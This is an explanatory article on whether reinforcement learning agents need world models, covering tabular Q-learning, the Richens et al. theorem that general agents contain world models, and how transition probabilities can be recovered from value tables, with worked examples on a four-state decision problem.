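# Acting Optimally Without a World Model: Q-Tables, Value-Equivalent Models and the Theorems That General Agents Must Model Their World

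## Decision problems, value functions and three senses of having a model

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to behave well from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions. An agent is anything that takes in a situation and picks an action, such as a backgammon program or the controller of a robot arm. Researchers have long asked whether a successful agent needs a model of its world, meaning some record of what its actions lead to.

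Two results seem to disagree about whether an agent needs a model of its world. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that an agent can learn to act optimally using a table that holds one number for each action in each situation. The agent looks up its present situation and takes the action with the highest number. The table doesn't record where an action leads, and Watkins and Dayan considered it a merit of the method that the agent need not build a map of its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Whether the two results conflict depends on what counts as having a model and on how much the agent has to be able to do.

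### The parts of a decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), described here as in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent observes the *state*, which is the situation it is in, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward*, which is a single number. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is its battery charge (high or low), and the actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

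The *transition kernel*, or dynamics, is the table of probabilities P(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s'. These probabilities are "Markov" if the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state more than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives on the next step, γ if it arrives one step later, and γ² one step after that. When γ is 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The agent's task is to maximise the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

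A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it assigns one action to each state. The value V(s) of a state under some policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onward if the agent follows the policy. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the same quantity with one change: the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy from then on. V* and Q* are the values under optimal play. The Bellman optimality equation ties each optimal Q-value to the Q-values of the states that may come next:

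Q*(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × ( r(s,a,s') + γ max Q*(s',a') )

The sum runs over the possible next states s', r(s,a,s') is the expected reward for that transition, and the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. The value of an action is thus an average, over the states it might lead to, of the reward for getting there plus the discounted value of the best action from there. V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) over the actions available in s. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the equation.

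The puzzle depends on the difference between V* and Q*. An agent that holds only V* has a score for each state but no information about how to reach the states with high scores. It needs the transition kernel to work out where each action leads before it can compare the actions. Q* already contains the results of every such one-step search, so an agent that holds it can choose optimally, in Sutton and Barto's words, "without having to know anything about the environment's dynamics".

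The Q-values do depend on the kernel, however, because it appears on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. An agent that already has the Q-values can do without the kernel, but how much of the kernel one can recover from them is a separate question. The kernel is *identifiable* from the Q-values if they determine it uniquely.

### A four-state example

The cases that follow use a small MDP with four states, A, B, C and G, and two actions, x and y.

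| State | Where x leads | Where y leads |
|---|---|---|
| A | B with probability p, C with probability 1−p | A |
| B | G | A |
| C | G | A |
| G | A | A |

The agent receives a reward of 1 when it enters G, and then the task ends. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

In this environment, chance plays a role only when the agent takes x in A, so p is a convenient number to look for. For any agent that does well here, we can ask whether it stores p explicitly and, if not, whether someone could still work out p from what the agent stores or does.

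The kernel describes the environment, while the reward and the discount factor describe the task, so the same environment can be used for many tasks. The task here ends when the agent reaches G, so the bottom row of the table doesn't affect it. If the reward were instead for entering C, or for passing through B twice, it would matter that the agent can get from G back to A. Richens and colleagues use an MDP without a reward or discount factor, which they call a controlled Markov process, and add the goals separately. They also assume that every state is reachable from every other, which is true in the example as long as p is neither 0 nor 1.

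### Explicit, recoverable and used models

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls it "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things it refers to. Zhu adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), papers can report strong progress under one definition of the term and still not be comparable with papers that use another.

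Richens and colleagues define a world model fairly strictly, as an approximation of the transition kernel in which every probability is within some known error of the true one. This excludes a representation of only the present state, such as a neural network's internal picture of a game board. Even under this definition, an agent can "have" the kernel in at least three senses.

An agent has an *explicit model* if it stores an estimate of the kernel itself, which it or anyone else can query for the next state. Suppose a program tries action x in state A a hundred times, lands in B seventy times, and writes 0.7 in a table under "A, x, B". A query about x in A now returns B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) similarly describes explicit models as direct access to a learned transition mechanism. An agent with that access can simulate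 a course of action before committing to it.

A *recoverable model* is a kernel that an outside procedure can compute from the agent's policy or values, whether or not the agent ever computes it. Suppose an agent in A can take either a fixed sum of money or x, which pays a dollar if the agent lands in B. The agent has a stored answer for every sum from 1 cent to 99 cents, and each answer maximises its expected winnings. If it takes x whenever the sum is 69 cents or less and the money whenever the sum is 71 cents or more, an observer can conclude that p is about 0.7. Yet the agent may consist only of a list of ninety-nine answers, none of which is an estimate of p.

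Much of the recent theory concerns models in this second sense. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much information about the world one can extract from an optimal policy, and they make no claim about the form that any internal model must take. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model for any particular purpose, such as planning.

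A *used model* is a set of internal predictions about what actions lead to, where the predictions play a causal part in choosing the agent's actions. We can test for this by altering the predictions and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose a program stores the kernel of the four-state example, and we swap its two entries for B, so that the stored table now has y leading to G and x leading back to A. If the program plans from this table, it will start to take y in B, and it will fail. If its behaviour does not change, it is not using the table to choose its actions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of neural networks, run tests of this kind. As Richens and colleagues describe it, these researchers alter a network's internal representation of some feature of the world and check whether the network then acts as if the world itself had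 changed.

These properties can occur separately. A program may store a kernel, and so have an explicit model, but never use it. A model can be recovered from the list of ninety-nine answers, although the list contains no explicit model. An agent may also learn a good model but plan so badly with it that its behaviour reveals little. Richens and colleagues concede that their procedure may miss what such an agent has learned, where inspecting its internals might succeed.

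Some of the disagreement about world models goes away once each side says which sense of "model" it means. Someone who denies that a Q-table has a model probably means an explicit one, while someone who insists that every capable agent has a model may mean a recoverable one. That still leaves open whether p can be recovered from a Q-table at all, and for how many tasks the table would have to work.

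### The good regulator theorem

The claim that success requires a model is older than most of reinforcement learning. Its best-known statement is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), a paper from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. A regulator is a device that keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In their setting, the system's state and the regulator's response jointly determine the outcome, and regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their scatter, is as low as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives two different responses to the same system state, and these produce different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by shifting towards one of the two responses, so it is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses to a given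 state produce the same outcome, so all but one can be discarded. This leaves a mapping from system states to regulator actions, which is the "model" of the title. Conant and Ashby believed they had shown that model-making was necessary rather than optional, and had given the study of the brain a theoretical foundation.

The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests, because a mapping from states to actions is little more than a deterministic policy. Richens and colleagues point out that the mapping may be constant. A rule that picks x in all four states of the example has the required form, but it contains no information about where x leads. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copies its input would also count as a model, and that the proof tacitly assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and so has no need to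 reconstruct it. Conant and Ashby themselves admit that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, and their only objection to these is that they are unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem for a broader class of agents. It states that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. But the beliefs are partly the observer's attribution, and they may be trivial, which allows the theorem to cover the many simple artificial creatures that do their jobs with no apparent model. Neither theorem guarantees that anyone could learn p from a successful agent.

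### Why later authors turned to many tasks

An agent with one fixed task can remain ignorant of anything that makes no difference to that task, which suggests that a stronger theorem should ask more of the agent. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem does this by giving the regulator many possible "games" to play. The regulator receives information in two rounds. It stores a summary of the first round, the second round determines which game it has to play, and then it acts. Suppose that for any two different conclusions it might draw about the system from the first round, the best play differs in at least one game. The summary must then keep those conclusions apart, because the regulator does not yet know which game it will play. Suppose also that the regulator stores no more than it needs. Wentworth proves that an optimal summary then corresponds exactly to the probability distribution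 over the system's states given the first round of data. The regulator therefore carries a substantial model inside it, but this is a model of the system's state, not of what actions lead to.

The two modern theorems extend the idea to the consequences of actions. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that performs well across enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that both proofs treat the agent as a mapping from a known task or environment to a policy, and recover the model by querying that mapping at different inputs. The ninety-nine offers work in the same way. A single answer would show only whether p is above or below some figure, so it takes the whole series to estimate p closely.

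Competence across tasks also addresses a second weakness of earlier results. Classical theorems show that an agent whose choices are suitably consistent behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires. Richens and colleagues object that it may be possible to fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts purely at random, and that such a fit does not show whether the agent has learned anything true. They therefore measure success in the actual environment. If an agent keeps choosing the option more likely to succeed there, its choices carry information about the true probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since extended the result to agents that randomise and to partially observable environments, and has reduced the range of goals the proof requires.

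The assumption of generality is still demanding. Harwood and colleagues accept it as valid but find the class of goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural, and they prefer to study a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. They note that such a policy does not contain full information about its environment.

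## Tabular Q-learning: acting optimally from a table of values

Q-learning is *model-free* because it finds an optimal policy for a single reward function without estimating the transition kernel. In tabular Q-learning, the agent improves a table of Q-values by trial and error, one entry at a time.

### Learning from one transition at a time

The agent starts with an arbitrary table, often all zeros. At each step it is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s'. It then changes one entry of the table:

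Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) )

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old entry. The *target*, r + γ max Q(s',a'), adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action a' in the new state, according to the current table. The whole bracket is the gap between the target and the old entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that gap the agent closes. If s' ends the task, no reward can follow, so the term with the maximum is 0.

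The target looks like the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, except that it uses the one next state that occurred instead of a probability-weighted sum over possible next states.

In the four-state example, let the learning rate be 0.5 and every table entry start at 0. The agent takes x in B, enters G and receives a reward of 1. The target is 1, so Q(B,x) rises from 0 to 0.5. Later the agent takes x in A and lands in B. It receives no reward, but the best entry for B is now 0.5, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and Q(A,x) rises to 0.225. The reward at G now affects the entry for A, two steps away. If these two transitions had come in the opposite order, Q(A,x) would still be 0.

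With enough experience, the table settles at these values:

| State | Q*(s,x) | Q*(s,y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 1 | 0.81 |
| C | 1 | 0.81 |

Taking x in B or C earns the reward immediately. Taking x in A earns it one step later, so its value is 0.9. Taking y in any state leaves the agent in A one step later, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent therefore takes x in every state, which is optimal. The table is the same for every p because B and C have the same value.

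### Why the table converges

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to Q* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink suitably. For each state-action pair, the rates must have an infinite sum, but the sum of their squares must be finite. A rate of 1/n on the nth try meets this condition. The example's constant rate of 0.5 violates it but still works because the only random transition leads to two states of equal value. The theorem also assumes a separate entry for each pair, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge when the agent represents the values in another way.

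Infinitely many tries is a strong requirement, but according to Watkins and Dayan, no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment with fewer.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose first that the agent knew the kernel. It could then compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every entry of any table and write the results into a new table. This operation, the Bellman operator, is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together. If two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their best values for any next state also differ by at most d. Averaging over next states cannot increase that difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so the new tables differ by at most γd. Since the operator leaves Q* unchanged, applying it repeatedly moves any starting table towards Q*. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds.

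A Q-learner cannot compute the average over next states. But the environment picks each next state with the probability given in the kernel, so over many tries the sampled targets average out to what the operator would have produced. Because the learning rates have an infinite sum, an entry can move any distance from its starting value, and because their squares have a finite sum, the random fluctuations die away. Tsitsiklis proved convergence along these lines in 1994 by treating Q-learning as repeatedly applying a mapping under random noise.

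Watkins and Dayan's own proof takes a different approach, which bears on whether the method contains a hidden model. They imagine writing each transition on a card, together with its learning rate, and stacking the cards in order on top of a bottom card that holds the initial table. The deck defines an artificial MDP. To take an action in some state, a player goes down the deck until a card matches that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial value, and the game ends.

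The optimal Q-values of this game are exactly the entries in the agent's current table. After the two updates above, for instance, a player who takes x in A gets heads on the upper card with probability 0.5 and moves to B. There, x gets heads on the lower card with probability 0.5 and earns a reward of 1. With one step of discounting, the value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, which matches the table's entry for Q(A,x). Watkins and Dayan show that the game's transition probabilities approach those of the real environment as the deck grows, so the table approaches Q*.

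At every moment, the table is the exact solution to a model built from the agent's past experience. The agent never stores that model, because it discards each experience after a single update.

### What the agent stores

The Q-learner can discard its transitions because the environment keeps supplying new ones throughout learning. Once the table has converged, the agent can act from it without them. The traditional alternative is to estimate the kernel and the rewards, then plan as if the estimates were exact. Watkins and Dayan warn that this assumption, known as certainty equivalence, is a drawback early in learning.

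With |S| states and |A| actions, a Q-table has |S||A| entries, while a full transition kernel has on the order of |S|²|A| probabilities. The four-state example has 8 entries and 32 probabilities, while 1,000 states and 10 actions give 10,000 entries and 10 million probabilities. The gap narrows if each action can lead to only a few states, because the agent can leave out the zero probabilities. In the example, that leaves nine of the 32. In a deterministic environment, a model needs only one next state for each state-action pair, so it need not be much larger than a Q-table.

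### When the reward moves

Suppose the reward moves from G to C. The agent now receives 1 for entering C, where the task ends, and nothing for entering G. The kernel does not change.

In B, x still has the higher value in the old table, 1 against 0.81. But x now leads to G, where there is no reward and both actions lead back to A. Taking y would have saved the agent a step by leading directly to A. In A, x also has the higher value in the old table. It is still the correct action, but only by coincidence, because its value of 0.9 reflects how far away G is. No entry records that x in A ever leads to C.

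An agent that has stored the kernel needs only the new reward to solve the Bellman equation again, without taking a step. If p is 0.7, it gets 0.69 for x in A, 0.62 for y in B and 0.56 for x in B, so it switches to y in B. The Q-learner has to return to B, take x, find no reward and lower that one entry. It also has to land in C before any entry can reflect the reward there.

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, used a change of reward to test artificial agents. In one version, the agent moves around a grid of 25 by 4 cells with an exit at each end. At first, one exit gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from most of the grid. The researchers then cut the first exit's reward to 1. They train the agent only from starting points beyond a one-way passage near that exit, so it can discover the cut but cannot return to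 the rest of the grid. Finally, they put it back on the full grid and measure how much more training it needs before it reliably goes to the other exit from the middle. The score counts training steps, weighted by the share of test runs that fail.

An agent that learned a table of transitions and replanned fully at each step scored 0, meaning it needed no further training. It still scored 0 when the researchers made it learn its model ten times more slowly, so the score does not simply reflect learning speed. Q-learning scored about 39,500. Its entries for the middle of the grid still reflected the reward of 4 and could change only as the agent revisited those cells.

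Storing a model was not enough to score 0, however. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried an agent that learned the same kind of model but made only one value update per step instead of planning fully. It scored about 1,700, and about 15,700 when irrelevant features made its state space ten times larger. The test detects whether an agent uses a model, so an agent with an explicit model can fail it by planning badly.

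### Latent learning in rats

Psychologists were using tests like this well before anyone wrote down the Q-learning rule. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces them to a dispute in the first half of the twentieth century. Stimulus-response theorists held that a rat in a maze learns to connect each situation with a response, while Edward Tolman held that it forms a "cognitive map" of the maze and uses it to find its way.

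In experiments by Blodgett and later Tolman, some rats explored a maze for several days without finding food. As Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) recount in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, these rats showed no apparent drop in wrong turns during that time. When food appeared at the goal, 3 to 11 days later, they had a significant advantage over rats that had received food from the start but had not explored beforehand. They had learned something about the maze before their behaviour showed it, which is why this is called *latent learning*.

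A Q-learner that starts from zeros would have no such advantage. Without rewards, every target is 0 + 0.9 × 0, so every updated entry stays at zero. After ten days in the maze, its table would be the same as that of an agent that had never been there. An agent that estimates the kernel can learn as much from an unrewarded step as from a rewarded one.

Later researchers switched from mazes to levers, partly because animals may have special mechanisms for dealing with space, as Dolan and Dayan note. In an outcome-devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unpalatable. They deliver no food during the test, so the rat cannot learn from it that pressing now brings something bad. After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food, which suggests that they combine what they know about the lever with the food's new value. After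 long training, they tend to keep pressing. Dolan and Dayan link the early, flexible behaviour to planning with a model and the later habit to model-free learning, and regard the two as ends of a spectrum.

Latent learning counts against a bare table of values, but it does not prove that the rat has stored a kernel. The *successor representation* lies between the two. For each state and action, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state under its present policy, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these numbers by the states' rewards and adding up the results gives Q-values. In the four-state example with p at 0.7, an agent that always takes x and stops at G would store 0.27 for visits to C after y in B (a chance of 0.3, discounted by one step) and 0 for visits to C after x in B. When the reward moves to C, the agent switches to y in B at once, as the planner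 does. But it values A at 0.3 instead of the correct 0.69, because its stored numbers were calculated for a policy that takes x in B.

Rats may also show this dependence on past behaviour. In one earlier experiment, rats whose unrewarded trials ended where food would later be placed learned faster afterwards than rats that had explored for the same time without their trials ending there. Menezes and colleagues reproduced the pattern with simulated agents that used a successor representation. A kernel, by contrast, does not depend on where the agent was heading when it recorded the transitions, although an agent that avoids part of a maze will still know little about that part.

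### Is a memory of past transitions a model?

Many modern Q-learners keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions, each with its state, action, reward and next state. Between steps in the environment, the agent draws transitions from the buffer and applies the Q-learning update to them again. Suppose an agent goes from A to B and then to G, updating as it goes. Q(A,x) is still 0 afterwards, because the entries for B were 0 when the agent left A. If the agent then replays the first transition, Q(A,x) rises to 0.225 without another visit to A.

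Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, compare replay with Dyna, a 1990 design in which an agent learns a model and then learns from both real transitions and ones the model generates. Both agents plan, in the sense that they use extra computation to improve their behaviour without new data. If Dyna's model perfectly matches the transitions so far, and the agent queries it only at states it has visited, its updates are indistinguishable from replay. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore argue that an imperfect learned model, queried only at visited states, should probably do no better than a replay buffer.

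They tested this on 26 Atari games. Their replay agent was a version of Rainbow DQN, which stores its Q-values in a neural network. They compared it with SimPLe, which learns to predict the game's screen and trains its policy entirely on simulated play. The replay agent needed 70,000 interactions to match the score SimPLe reached after about 100,000. By 100,000, its median score was roughly 25% higher, and it did better in 17 of the 26 games. It drew 3.2 million transitions from memory, while SimPLe generated 15.2 million.

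A buffer contains no answer for a state the agent has never visited or an action it has never tried in a given state, though a learned model may provide one. Van Hasselt and colleagues expect learned models to be more useful for looking ahead from the agent's present situation, which in a rich environment will rarely match anything in memory exactly.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) examines what a learned model can add. It compares two ways to narrow down Q* from a record of some transitions, given a set of possible deterministic environments with the same known reward. The first keeps every candidate that satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions, which is close to running Q-learning on a fixed buffer until it converges. The second rules out the environments that conflict with the record and keeps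 only the Q-values that are optimal in at least one of the remaining environments. The paper proves that the second method never leaves more candidates than the first and sometimes leaves fewer. But if any action in any state might lead to any other state, as a tabular model allows, the two methods leave the same candidates.

The advantage of a model therefore depends on generalization. Young and colleagues illustrate this with neural networks trained on nine-cell mazes. The training data covered every transition in mazes with one wall, but only the transitions along the correct path in some mazes with two walls. The Q-learner failed in the two-wall mazes. In every one-wall maze, moving up from the bottom middle cell is better than moving right, but one of the two-wall mazes requires moving right. Young and colleagues had predicted that the Q-learner would still prefer to move up. The agents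 that first learned a model succeeded. The result of a move can be predicted from only the agent's position and whether a wall blocks the next cell, however many walls the maze has.

By the definitions used here, a replay buffer amounts to an explicit model of the states and actions it covers, because anyone can estimate p from it by counting how often x in A led to B. Someone could also rewrite the stored rewards after the move from G to C, repeat the updates and get a new table without further experience. An ordinary replay agent instead keeps learning from the old rewards, so it may fail the reward-change test even though its memory contains what it needs to pass.

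Watkins and Dayan noted that there is "more of a continuum" between Q-learning and planning with an estimated kernel. An agent that replays its stored transitions infinitely often learns the actions that are optimal for the sample it has observed, just as if it had estimated the kernel from that sample and planned with it. A Q-learner with a large buffer is therefore a poor example of an agent without a model, and the original Q-learner, which keeps only its table, is a better one.

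## What value tables reveal about the environment, for one goal and for many

Any model that the original Q-learner has must be recoverable from its Q-values or from the policy they produce. An observer who knows the Q-values, the rewards and the discount factor can try to solve the Bellman equation for the transition probabilities. Whether this works depends mainly on how many goals the agent has values for and on whether its actions have random outcomes.

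### One goal

In the four-state example with the reward at G, it helps to give each state an *arrival value*, which is the reward for entering the state plus the discounted value of being there. Entering G is worth 1, since the reward comes at once and the task ends. Entering B or C is worth 0.9, and entering A is worth 0.81. By the Bellman equation, the Q-value of an action is the average arrival value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The table gives 0.9 for x in A, so the probabilities for that action must satisfy

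0.81 P(A) + 0.9 P(B) + 0.9 P(C) + 1 P(G) = 0.9

Every split between B and C satisfies this, so the table is the same for every p. Quite different kernels also fit. If x led straight to G with probability 9/19 and otherwise left the agent in A, Q(A,x) would still be 0.9. The policy doesn't distinguish these environments either, because taking x in every state is optimal in all of them.

The table does determine some other parts of the kernel. A Q-value is an average of arrival values, weighted by transition probabilities, so it can equal the highest or lowest arrival value only if all the probability falls on states with that value. The Q-value of x in B is 1, the highest arrival value, which only G has, so x in B must always lead to G. The Q-value of y is 0.81 wherever it is taken. That is the lowest arrival value, and only A has it, so y must lead to A. The Q-value of x in A is 0.9, which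 lies between the extremes, so several sets of transition probabilities could produce it.

In a random environment with n states, each action in each state has n−1 unknown transition probabilities, because all n must sum to 1. Each Q-value supplies only one equation, so with more than two states there are too few equations to determine the probabilities, and many transition kernels typically fit the same Q-table. These kernels are *value-equivalent* for that task, and some designers of model-learning agents exploit this equivalence.

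Even without chance, Q-values may not reveal where a move leads. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with no randomness and a single reward at the goal. The value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal, so the Q-values show whether a move brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant cells it leads to.

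### The information in one optimal policy

Suppose an observer knows an environment's reward function, its number of states n and its number of actions m, and starts with a uniform prior over all possible kernels. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This holds for every reward function that depends only on the state and gives at least two states different rewards. With four states and two actions, the observer gains 4 bits.

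The proof shows that every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. For any two policies, we can swap the transition probabilities of their chosen actions in each state where they differ. In the four-state example, the first policy might take x everywhere, and the second might take y in A and x elsewhere. After the swap, y in A leads to B or C, and x in A leads back to A. The second policy now moves the agent exactly as the first did before, so if the first was optimal in the old environment, the second is optimal in the new one. The swap only exchanges coordinates in the space of kernels, so it preserves volume. The set of environments in which the first policy is optimal therefore has the same volume as the set for the second.

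Ties, where several policies are optimal together, could undermine this division if they were common. Harwood and colleagues address this by showing that the difference in value between two policies is a real-analytic function of the transition probabilities, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, and they construct an environment where it isn't zero. Ties do occur, as in G, where both actions lead to A, but the set of environments with ties has no volume.

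The mⁿ deterministic policies divide the space of kernels into mⁿ equal parts, so learning which part contains the true kernel provides log mⁿ = n log m bits. With 16 policies in the four-state case, the observer can rule out 15/16 of the possible kernels. Much about the kernel remains unknown, because it has 24 free probabilities and each can take any value in a continuous range.

The result depends on the observer's prior beliefs. It holds for the uniform prior and for any other prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, which means the observer has no idea in advance which action does what. For other priors, n log m is only an upper limit. An observer who already knows the whole kernel of the four-state example except for p, for instance, learns nothing about p from the optimal policy. The proof also covers only deterministic, memoryless, fully optimal policies.

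### When every action has one outcome

A single value table can reveal much more if the environment is deterministic. The average in the Bellman equation then has only one term, so the Q-value of an action equals the arrival value of the next state. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, uses this to identify the next state by subtracting the known reward from the Q-value, dividing by the discount factor, and finding the state with the resulting value. This works if no two states have the same value, even when the Q-values are slightly wrong. With a discount factor of 0.9, they can be off by up to about 24% of the smallest gap between state values. In a small tabular test with accurately computed values, the procedure found the correct next state for every state and action.

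If two states have the same value, the procedure returns both as candidates. Adamczyk suggests comparing the candidates from several value functions, for different policies or tasks, because the true next state must be among the candidates every time. Turner (2022) had already proved, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that optimal value functions encode a deterministic environment. Letcher and colleagues summarise this as an encoding up to isomorphism, so the value functions determine the environment's structure but not its labels.

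Letcher and colleagues prove that in any finite deterministic MDP, and for any policy, almost every reward function gives all the states different arrival values, so one goal is enough to recover the whole kernel. The exceptions, where states tie, have zero volume in the space of reward functions. Rewards that people write by hand are often among these exceptions, though, such as a single reward at the end of a maze. Adding a little random noise to each state's reward breaks the ties with probability 1. If the errors in the Q-values may reach half the smallest gap between arrival values, no procedure can guarantee the right answer.

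### A second goal

In the four-state example, moving the reward from G to C, as in the last section, is enough to reveal p. The agent takes x in A and reaches C with probability 1−p. Otherwise it lands in B and takes y back to A to try again. This detour costs two steps of discounting, so

Q(A,x) = (1−p) + p × 0.81 × Q(A,x)

and therefore

Q(A,x) = (1−p) / (1−0.81p)

When p is 0.7, the value is 0.693. The value falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1, so an observer who sees 0.693 can work out that p is 0.7.

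For every p below 1, the optimal policy is to take x in A and y in B. However unlikely C is, the agent can do no better than to keep trying. The values therefore contain information that is missing from the policy, which shows only which action has the higher value, not by how much.

This calculation assumed that the observer already knew that x in A leads only to B or C. Without that knowledge, there are still three unknown probabilities and one equation. The agent would need values for more goals. Suppose it has learned four tasks, one for reaching each state, and that each task ends when the agent enters its target. With p at 0.7, these are the arrival values and the Q-values for x in A:

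| Task | Entering A | Entering B | Entering C | Entering G | Q(A,x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reach B | 0.832 | 1 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.925 |
| Reach C | 0.624 | 0.561 | 1 | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| Reach G | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each row gives one equation for the same four probabilities. In the row for C, for instance, 0.624 P(A) + 0.561 P(B) + P(C) + 0.561 P(G) must equal 0.693. The only probabilities that satisfy all four equations are 0.7 for B, 0.3 for C and 0 for both A and G. The observer has therefore recovered p without knowing beforehand where x leads.

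### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues, who include Richens, study this method in general. They consider agents that learn Q-values for many goals, as in *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, where the goal is an extra input to the agent. Let M be the table of arrival values, with a row for each goal and a column for each state. The Bellman equation for an action a in a state s is then a set of linear equations:

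M P(s,a) = Q(s,a)

Here P(s,a) is the unknown list of probabilities for the next state, and Q(s,a) is the list of Q-values for that action, one for each goal. M contains only rewards and discounted values, so an observer can compute it from the Q-values, the policy and the rewards without interacting with the environment.

To solve the equations, Letcher and colleagues introduce *P-learning*, a mirror image of Q-learning. Q-learning adjusts the values to fit the environment, while P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts a candidate kernel to fit them. In the tabular version, each step is

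P(s,a) ← P(s,a) − α Mᵀ ( M P(s,a) − Q(s,a) )

The term in brackets is the gap between the Q-values that the candidate kernel implies and the agent's actual Q-values. Multiplying by Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns exchanged, distributes that gap over the possible next states in proportion to their arrival values, and α is the step size.

For small enough α, the procedure converges to

M⁺Q(s,a) + (I − M⁺M) P₀(s,a)

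where P₀ is the observer's first guess, I is the identity matrix and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which does the work of an inverse even when M doesn't have one. The result is the best-fitting kernel that lies closest to the first guess. If the columns of M are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, M⁺M equals I and the second term vanishes. The answer is then the same whatever the guess, and it is the true kernel if the Q-values are exact.

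Otherwise, part of the observer's initial guess survives. With only the "reach G" row, an observer who guesses 0.5 for B and 0.5 for C will keep those numbers because they already fit the Q-value. An observer who guesses 0.9 and 0.1 will keep those for the same reason. Starting from 0.25 for every state, P-learning ends at about 0.249 for each. These numbers fit the Q-value but no longer sum to 1. Letcher and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the numbers within the valid range for probabilities, but it cannot supply the missing information.

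### How many goals it takes

Letcher and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of reward functions, a finite environment with random outcomes can be recovered from the values for as many goals as it has states. The natural choice of one goal per state also works for any given set of policies, except at a finite number of discount factors. They give an example with three states and three actions where this choice fails only at a discount factor of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

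Fewer goals are enough when each action can lead to only a few states. If there are at most N possible next states and the observer knows which ones they are, N−1 goals generally suffice. If the observer knows only the number N, it takes 2N−1. The task of reaching C revealed p by itself because x in A has two possible outcomes, so one goal is enough if the observer knows what they are. The task of reaching G is an exception because B and C have the same arrival value.

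With one goal per state, the agent has |S|²|A| Q-values, the same as the number of entries in a full transition kernel. So a set of tables that is guaranteed to determine any stochastic environment in this way is no smaller than the model it replaces.

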